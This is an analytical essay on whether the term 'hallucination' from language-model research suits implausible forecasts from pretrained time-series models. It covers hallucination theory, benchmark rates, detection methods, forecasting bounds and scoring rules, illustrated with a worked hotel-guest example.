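Kalai and Vempala do not consider hallucination inevitable, despite the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues agree and offer a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of answers could reply to a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text, because people don't write "I don't know" nearly that often. The lower bound on hallucination therefore applies to base models, and further training can lower the error rate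 while worsening calibration. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says hallucination is avoidable, because models can decline to answer when they are uncertain.

Web search reduces hallucination, but OpenAI argues that even better models with search will never reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer. When a search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards the model for guessing, so greater knowledge alone won't stop hallucination.

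The assumptions of the theory are harder to defend. Kalai and Vempala's simplest result requires all unseen claims to be equally likely to be true, given the training text. Real facts usually follow patterns. If someone eats the same sandwich in the same café every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly state a lunch it has never read about. The minimum hallucination rate also depends on there being many more false claims than true ones. *Innovation* (2026) restates this condition using an error term that shrinks as the number of unseen claims grows. A calibrated model is certain to hallucinate only if the probability of unseen facts exceeds that term. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/|E| equals 2 and the singleton formula guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem for such questions.

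The papers also disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala say that mistakes in arithmetic may not count, while the 2025 paper treats miscounted letters as a standard example. The 2025 paper's theorem covers any set of errors, and hallucinations are the plausible falsehoods among them. The theorem also does not account for the size of an error, so a birthday one day off counts the same as one six months off.

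### How often current models guess

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models give open answers without tools such as web search, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

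If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, 100 incorrectly and 20 partially, and declines 280, its hallucination rate is 25%, because it answered incorrectly on 100 of the 400 questions it didn't get fully right. Only 10% of all its responses are incorrect. The rate is only roughly the share of unknown answers that the model guessed, because lucky guesses count as correct. A model that guesses on 200 of 400 unknown questions and gets 50 right has a rate of 150/350, or 43%, rather than 50%.

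The table combines results from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
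| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model, behind only Claude Fable 5.2, but when it didn't get an answer right, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, 10 points more than Argon. Given their hallucination rates, Carbon was wrong on about 5% of all questions and Argon on about 2%. Claude Opus 5.5's hallucination rate and its net score of 48 (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect) imply that it was right on about 65% and wrong on about 17%. Whether the extra correct answers are worth the extra errors depends on how much an error would harm the user.

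Developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models' rates run from 4% to 59%, so the incentive to raise accuracy scores can't by itself determine how much a model guesses. This firm's overall index now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. For a model with Carbon's results, an extra guess raises the index only if it has more than about a 58% chance of being right.

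When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Carbon scored 54 in October 2026, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

Other measures give very different hallucination rates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI first published a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis's rate for the same model is 50%, but its test is meant to be hard and the rate excludes every question the model answered correctly. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked and which were counted.

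### Detecting hallucination in text

One way to detect hallucination is to ask the same question several times, because a model's answers tend to vary more when it hasn't learned the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Answers with the same meaning can be worded differently, so a program first has to group them by meaning. It can then measure their spread with the entropy, −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, while ten answers split into groups of four, three and three have an entropy of about 1.09.

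Repeated sampling works best when there are many possible wrong answers. Two random guesses at a birthday agree only once in 365 tries. But if a model counting the Ds in a word answers two or three with equal probability, and both are wrong, two of its answers agree half the time, and the error then passes the check. The method also misses falsehoods the model learned from its training text and repeats consistently. Each check requires extra runs of the model and can reject correct answers, which is why accuracy fell in the 2026 experiment.

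Other detectors use signals from inside the model. The simplest is the probability the model assigned to the words it produced. A low probability can be a sign of guessing, but it can also mean only that the same fact could be phrased in many ways. Another approach trains a small classifier on the network's hidden states, using statements that people have marked as true or false. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which such signals helped to identify hallucinations. This fits their theory, since a base model trained only to predict text will complete a sentence with a guess even if its hidden states contain signs of uncertainty. Users of commercial chatbots, like users of commercial forecasting services, normally can't see these states.

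## Is hallucination a useful name for an implausible forecast?

People who call implausible forecasts hallucinations usually start from the similarities between language models and pretrained forecasters. Carriero and colleagues prefer the name "time series language models" because the networks descend from text models and share much of their design. Both kinds of model continue a sequence, whether text or a time series, using patterns learned from a broad collection of examples. Both also produce output even when there is no basis for it. A chatbot may supply a birthday for someone who never appeared in its training text, and a forecaster that receives sixty random numbers will still return twelve more.

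The word has also led to useful work. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues took definitions of hallucination from language research and looked for a time-series counterpart to each. The counterpart of a false statement was a set of values unlike anything in a chosen dataset. The counterpart of an answer that contradicts itself or ignores the question was a set of values that breaks a known relation, and they built their detector to find this second kind. Zou and colleagues defined the word formally, which gave them something to measure and reduce.

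But a name can prompt good research without being accurate. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues acknowledge that their "distributional hallucination" is what other researchers call out-of-distribution data, and that they chose the new name because "hallucination" is common in work on language models. Other researchers only repeat the warning that time-series models hallucinate. In *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting*, Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024) tested TimesFM on value at risk, the daily loss that a stock should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1% or 10%. They write that pretrained time-series models are "prone to hallucinations" and cite a review of models for decision-making, but none of their tests measures this.

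### Is there a fact to get wrong?

A forecast of February's guest count can't be false when it is made in January, because there is no right number yet, whereas the right date already exists when a chatbot gives a wrong birthday. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues write that time series have "no clear-cut facts", only values that are more or less probable given a chosen dataset. They therefore doubt that two standard ways of detecting hallucination in text, looking up the answer and checking whether repeated answers agree, would work for time series.

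Disagreement between repeated answers is a sign that a chatbot is guessing, but a good forecaster should produce it. If a chatbot gives three different birthdays for one person, at least two are wrong. A forecaster that draws 430, 450 and 475 guests for February may be describing the uncertainty correctly.

Some of the facts that can be used to check a forecast already exist when the model makes it. If its forecasts for domestic and foreign guests don't add up to its forecast for all guests, the model has certainly made a mistake. A forecast that moves the hotel's peak to February conflicts with five years of August peaks, though a peak can move. A forecast of 45,000 guests is more than the hotel can hold, but the model wasn't given the building's size. An interest rate has no fixed limit that rules out a new record.

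Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that no single network can learn to forecast every kind of series, partly because there are "no universally invalid transitions" in time series. A sudden drop to zero may mean a broken sensor on a battery or a shop that has closed for the night. They also say that the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could come from a share price that drifts upwards or from a controlled machine that settles towards 10. This example is flawed because, in their equation for the machine, each step closes the same share of the remaining gap, so a step from 1 to 2 would lead to 2.89, not 3. But the general point still holds, because a short and noisy context often fits several processes, and it can then be hard to say that a forecast has the wrong pattern.

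Filling gaps in old records is closer to answering questions than forecasting is. A temperature missing from last Tuesday's record had a true value, and another thermometer may have recorded it. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues tested networks built to fill such gaps, so "hallucination" suits their case better than it suits forecasting.

### Does the failure look convincing?

Two papers use "hallucination" for opposite failures. Carriero and colleagues use it for obviously implausible forecasts, which they expect users to disregard automatically, while Goel and colleagues use it to warn of output that seems reasonable but is incorrect. The invented court cases that fooled lawyers were of the second kind because they looked real, whereas anyone who reads a forecast of 45,000 guests can see that it is wrong.

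Carriero and colleagues also use "hallucination" both ways. The March 2025 version of their paper first compares hallucination with the occasional unreasonable forecast. It later describes "entire periods" of hallucination, in the second half of the 1980s and from 2017 to 2019, in TimesFM's twelve-month forecasts of two gaps between interest rates. They say these periods left TimesFM's errors 15% to 20% larger than the AR(1)'s over the whole test.

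Those periods cover about eight of the test's thirty-five years. If TimesFM matched the AR(1) in the other years, and the AR(1)'s errors were the same size throughout, TimesFM's errors in the bad years were about 1.55 to 1.7 times the AR(1)'s. That is a poor record, but few users would reject a single forecast on sight because of it. A rule that rejects forecasts outside a set range can catch the absurd outliers, but detecting these long spells requires a record of past errors.

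The brain-signal output in *Biological Hallucinations in Time-Series Foundation Models* comes closest to the dictionary definition. A specialist might notice its errors, but most other people would not.

Goel and colleagues' results show another convincing-looking error in TimesFM's forecasts. Over 2,268 trading days, they counted how often losses on 91 stocks and one index exceeded the limit that TimesFM predicted would be exceeded on 10% of days. When the unmodified model forecast one day at a time, a statistical test found the frequency consistent with 10% for only 24 of the 92. That number rose to 91 after further training, while a simple rule based on the previous 512 days reached 82. The problem can't be seen in a single forecast, but the existing word "miscalibration" describes it exactly, and TimesFM's developers had already warned that they had not calibrated the model's quantile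 forecasts.

### Does the model misread its input?

A wrong-pattern forecast often resembles an unfaithful summary. The August peaks are in the context, as the opening year is in the hotel's brochure. In both cases, the output departs from the input. Zou and colleagues' evidence that context information fades inside the network supports this comparison. An out-of-range forecast can have the opposite cause. If the context contains the mistyped 45,000 and the program uses it to set the scale, the program is following its input too closely.

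Copying blurs the distinction. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) found that the original Chronos's forecasts on 135 artificial systems overlapped with the context significantly more than those of N-BEATS, a network trained separately on each system. On similar systems, *Context parroting* (2025) found that a simple copying rule was more accurate than Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai. So copying is often right. But a model that repeats the October of the trade fair copies its input faithfully from the wrong place, as a chatbot does when it answers a question about breakfast by quoting the brochure's paragraph on parking.

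A forecast can also depart from the context and be right. In the test by Carriero and colleagues, TimesFM predicted the US housing slump of 2007 almost perfectly a year ahead, perhaps because its training data included it. If so, the forecast resembles a summary that corrects the brochure's mistake from another source without saying so. Zou and colleagues' definition compares a forecast's dynamics with those of the context, so this forecast could count as a hallucination even though it was one of the most accurate in the study.

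### An unforeseeable future

Some forecasts fail because the context lacks the necessary information, however well the model uses it. Dai and colleagues call the resulting limit the Autoregressive Blindness Bound. They take it from a proposition in *Intervention-Aware Forecasting* (Xu, Wang and Xu, 2024), which shares two authors with the position paper.

In the simplest version, the next value is y = Ax + Bu, where x is the past, u is an outside event that isn't in the model's input, and A and B measure their effects. The best forecast from history alone replaces u with its average, μ. The remaining error is B(u − μ), and its variance is B²Σ, where Σ is the variance of u.

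Suppose the trade fair comes in one October out of five, at random, and adds 250 guests to the usual 600. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error, based on the guest counts alone, is 650. It misses by 50 guests in four years out of five and by 200 in the fifth, so its root mean squared error is 100. No model can do better without data on when the fair takes place.

This reasoning is sound for linear systems, but the bound applies more narrowly than Dai and colleagues suggest. They write that the minimum error grows with the magnitude of the event as well as its variance. But a fair held every October would have a large effect and cause no error, because the history would already include it. Xu and colleagues also assume that events are independent of the past, and any clue in the history lowers the minimum. For a nonlinear response, their formula replaces B with the slope of the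 response. The result is an approximation, not a guaranteed minimum, because the error it predicts keeps growing with the size of the shock, while a hotel can't lose more guests than it has.

The bound applies equally to the AR(1), the BVAR and a manager who has only the guest counts, so it can't explain why one of them does far worse than another on the same series. Lag-Llama's worst error ratio of 7.3 means that its mean squared error was about 53 times the AR(1)'s. The unavoidable part can't be larger than the AR(1)'s total squared error, so at least 98% of Lag-Llama's squared error on that series was avoidable.

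Dai and colleagues add that pretrained models are "confidently wrong" after a shock, but this doesn't follow from the bound. A model with no information about this year's fair is not overconfident if it gives 600 guests a probability of 80% and 850 guests 20%. Adler and colleagues found that the pretrained forecasters they tested were fairly well calibrated overall.

*Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It tested three pretrained models on traffic speeds. When traffic switched between flowing freely and being congested, the average error was 11 miles per hour, compared with 3 overall, and the models' 90% ranges contained far fewer than 90% of the outcomes. But even a perfect forecaster can look overconfident if researchers select the hours by what happened in them. If traffic switches without warning in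 10% of hours, a range that covers the outcomes in the other 90% is as reliable as promised, even though it misses every switch.

The argument about pretrained models also rests on an unproven suggestion by Dai and colleagues that training on unrelated fields turns a network into an expensive smoothing filter. They present this as an open hypothesis in one section but rely on it as fact in the next. Smoothing might explain flat forecasts, but it would not produce a forecast of 45,000 guests.

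The bound is still useful for separating errors caused by unforeseeable events from errors in how the model uses past data. A forecast of 600 guests for April 2020, made that January, was wrong because of an event outside the data, which is not a fault in the model. Forecasting 890 guests for February is a fault in the model, because it processed the data it had incorrectly.

If a forecast is wrong because the model lacks information, the remedy is to supply it. Xu and colleagues show that telling the model about an event removes the part of the error that event caused. If the hotel's model receives the dates of the fair, the error of 100 guests disappears. Users can supply known dates, other people's predictions such as weather reports, or imagined events. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests forecasters by giving them the future values of the variables that drive a series, so that they can make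 a separate forecast for each scenario. Extra information would not help a model that overlooks an August peak already in its context.

Dai and colleagues also propose measuring time to recovery, the number of steps after a sudden change until the model's error returns to its earlier level. This doesn't penalize the first miss, but it does penalize a model that still forecasts 600 guests after three months of closure. The measure needs refinement, because one lucky forecast ends the count, and if the series has become more volatile, the error may never return to its earlier level.

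### Do training and scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the guessing in language models to tests that give no credit for "I don't know". A forecasting model also has to answer, but it can give a wide range when it is uncertain, and the usual scores reward ranges that reflect its actual uncertainty.

Suppose February's count is equally likely to fall anywhere between 400 and 500 guests. The true 0.9 quantile is 490, and forecasting it gives an average quantile loss of 4.5. A model that gives 450 for every quantile, as if the count were certain, has an average loss of 12.5 at the 0.9 level. As Goel and colleagues explain, the average loss is smallest when the forecast equals the true quantile. Quantile loss therefore penalizes false certainty, whereas most language tests don't penalize a confident guess.

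Dai and colleagues object that the continuous ranked probability score, which combines the loss over all quantiles, favours smooth output just as squared error does. They are right that a smooth central line often scores well. But on average the true distribution scores best, however wide it is, so the metric doesn't reward false certainty. Its weakness is that it evaluates each step separately, so it can miss a path with the wrong shape.

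Scores for single-number forecasts give no credit for expressing doubt, but they favour compromise. A forecaster that can't tell whether there will be a fair minimises its expected squared error by forecasting 650, whereas a chatbot unsure which of two birthdays is right can't usefully answer with a date halfway between them. These scores therefore push forecasters towards forecasts that are too flat rather than towards invented peaks. An occasional absurd forecast may have little effect on a model's place on a leaderboard based on medians, but it doesn't improve it.

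### Do simple models fail in the same way?

Models without pretraining also produce out-of-range forecasts. An AR(1) with a coefficient of 1.05 does, and so did the VARs of spring 2020. Carriero and colleagues also report results for 2020, after the end of their main test period. The econometric models made some large errors in the second half of that year, especially the factor model on interest rates and the gaps between them. The study also tested Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that adds up the forecasts of many small decision trees, here fitted only to the US data. On data up to 2019, its worst error ratio at twelve months was 1.9, compared with 1.44 for TimesFM.

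Simple models also produce broken relations. Three AR(1) models fitted separately to domestic, foreign and total guests will usually give forecasts that don't quite add up. Simple models produce wrong patterns too, such as the flat line of the last-value rule, but a user can foresee these from the formula. A pretrained network can follow the August peak for one hotel and miss it for the next, and a user can't tell from its published description when this will happen.

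Failures in simple models show that a forecast can go far out of range without any cause specific to networks that resemble language models. They don't by themselves refute the comparison, because the statistical account by Kalai and colleagues covers simple language models too.

### Which forecasts fit the name?

The table applies the five questions to each kind of implausible forecast.

| Question | Out-of-range | Wrong-pattern | Broken-relation |
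|---|---|---|---|
| Does it conflict with a known fact? | Sometimes | With the past pattern, which may change | Yes |
| Does it look convincing? | Rarely | Often | Often, until someone checks the relation |
| Does the model misread its input? | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Does scoring reward it? | No | No | No |
| Do simple models do it too? | Yes, when unstable | Yes, but predictably | Yes, when fitted separately |

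Wrong-pattern forecasts fit the name "hallucination" best because they look ordinary but depart from the input. Broken-relation forecasts come close, and they are the only kind that is certainly wrong when the forecast is made. Out-of-range forecasts fit worst, although Carriero and colleagues first made the comparison about this kind. Even wrong-pattern forecasts resemble unfaithful text rather than invented facts, and there is little evidence that the forecasts and the text share a mechanism.

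### Other names and their remedies

Several older terms describe the same failures, and each suggests a different repair.

| Description | What goes wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation error | The forecast goes beyond what the data support | Range limits, priors or a simple replacement |
| Distribution shift | The series differs from the training data | Broader training data or fine-tuning |
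| Numerical instability | The calculation enlarges a small error | Robust scaling, clipping or fewer feedback steps |
| Design bias | The network's design favours certain patterns | A different patch size or training objective |

The term "extrapolation error" suits most out-of-range forecasts, including those of an unstable AR(1) model. It is less helpful for forecasts whose values are ordinary but whose pattern is wrong, since every forecast extrapolates in time.

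"Distribution shift" is a suitable name for the problem when a series has a cycle that was missing from the training data, which Wang and colleagues call spectral shift. But researchers use the term loosely. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, complain that recent work often confuses it with non-stationarity, a change over time in a series' own behaviour, such as its average or variance. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* treats the two as the same.

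The remedy depends on whether the series is non-stationary or unfamiliar to the network. If a hotel's guest numbers grow every year, the series is non-stationary, but a network trained on thousands of growing businesses has had many similar series in its training data. A regular 37-step cycle is stable but may still be new to the network. Fine-tuning might help with the unfamiliar cycle, while the growing series may only need a model that forecasts changes instead of levels.

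A user can test whether "numerical instability" is the right name by making small changes to the input. If raising the last guest count from 400 to 401 changes the forecast by hundreds of guests, the calculation is unstable. If the forecast stays at 45,000 after many such changes, the error has another cause. To study "design bias", Yu and colleagues changed one feature of a network at a time and observed which patterns it then favoured.

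Unlike "hallucination", all four names point to something the user can inspect. The remedies for hallucination in language models carry over only partly to forecasting. A future value can't be looked up, but handing the forecast over to a simple model is a workable equivalent of declining to answer.

### Objections to the word in language models

The word "hallucination" is also disputed in research on language models. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, notes that it invites a misleading comparison with human perception, since these models don't consciously perceive anything. He keeps the word anyway because it is so well established that he thinks insisting on a replacement would be futile.

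Rathkopf's definition is stricter than most. A hallucination must misrepresent its subject when interpreted as experts normally interpret such output. The misrepresentation must not be strategic, and the error must come from the model's own generation, not from the training data or the input. This would exclude a forecast ruined by a mistyped 45,000, because that error was already in the data.

The condition about interpretation matters too. Rathkopf gives the example of a website that generates pictures of cats that don't exist. The pictures mislead only people who take them for photographs of real cats. Similarly, one stray draw out of a hundred for February is not a false statement about February. It becomes misleading when a program averages it into a forecast and a manager reads the result as the expected number of guests.

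Rathkopf also rejects definitions based on distance from the training data, because an output unlike anything in the data may be a discovery. An April 2020 forecast of five guests, made after the closures, would have been correct even though it was unlike anything in the hotel's records.

Some critics prefer "confabulation", a term from neurology for false memories that a patient produces to fill a gap without meaning to deceive. It avoids suggesting that the model sees something, and it suits a language model's invented birthdays well. But it still compares the model with a human mind, and it doesn't separate implausible forecasts from good ones, because every forecast fills a gap.

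Others prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. They argue that pretraining rewards likely text instead of true text. One reply is that later training does reward correct answers, and that a model's hidden states often contain usable signs that a statement is false. The word suits forecasting models even less, since their training penalizes the distance between each forecast and what happened.

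### What would show a shared cause?

Similar-looking output is weak evidence, because different faults can produce it. Experiments on both kinds of network could provide better evidence.

Researchers could test the statistical account of invented facts with artificial series in which an opening shape determines a later one by an arbitrary rule, much as a name determines a birthday. They would include some pairs once in the training data and others many times. The account predicts how often a calibrated network that draws whole paths should produce a specific but wrong ending. If the observed rate matched that prediction, convincing wrong forecasts and invented birthdays would share a statistical cause, though this would do little to explain forecasts of 45,000 guests.

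Lost context information is a more promising candidate for a shared cause of wrong patterns. Zou and colleagues made strange forecasts rarer by strengthening the context signal inside a forecaster. Researchers could look for a corresponding signal in a language model that summarizes documents, strengthen it, and count the unfaithful statements. As a control, they would strengthen a randomly chosen part of each network's hidden states by the same amount. A shared cause would be likely if strengthening the context signal reduced both failures and the control reduced neither. Removing attention heads one at a time, as Bao and colleagues did, could then show whether similar components are responsible in both networks.

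Researchers could rerun a large set of implausible forecasts with robust scaling, the median instead of the mean, and a cleaned context. If most of the forecasts became reasonable, the cause would be how the numbers were handled, which has no counterpart when a chatbot invents a birthday.
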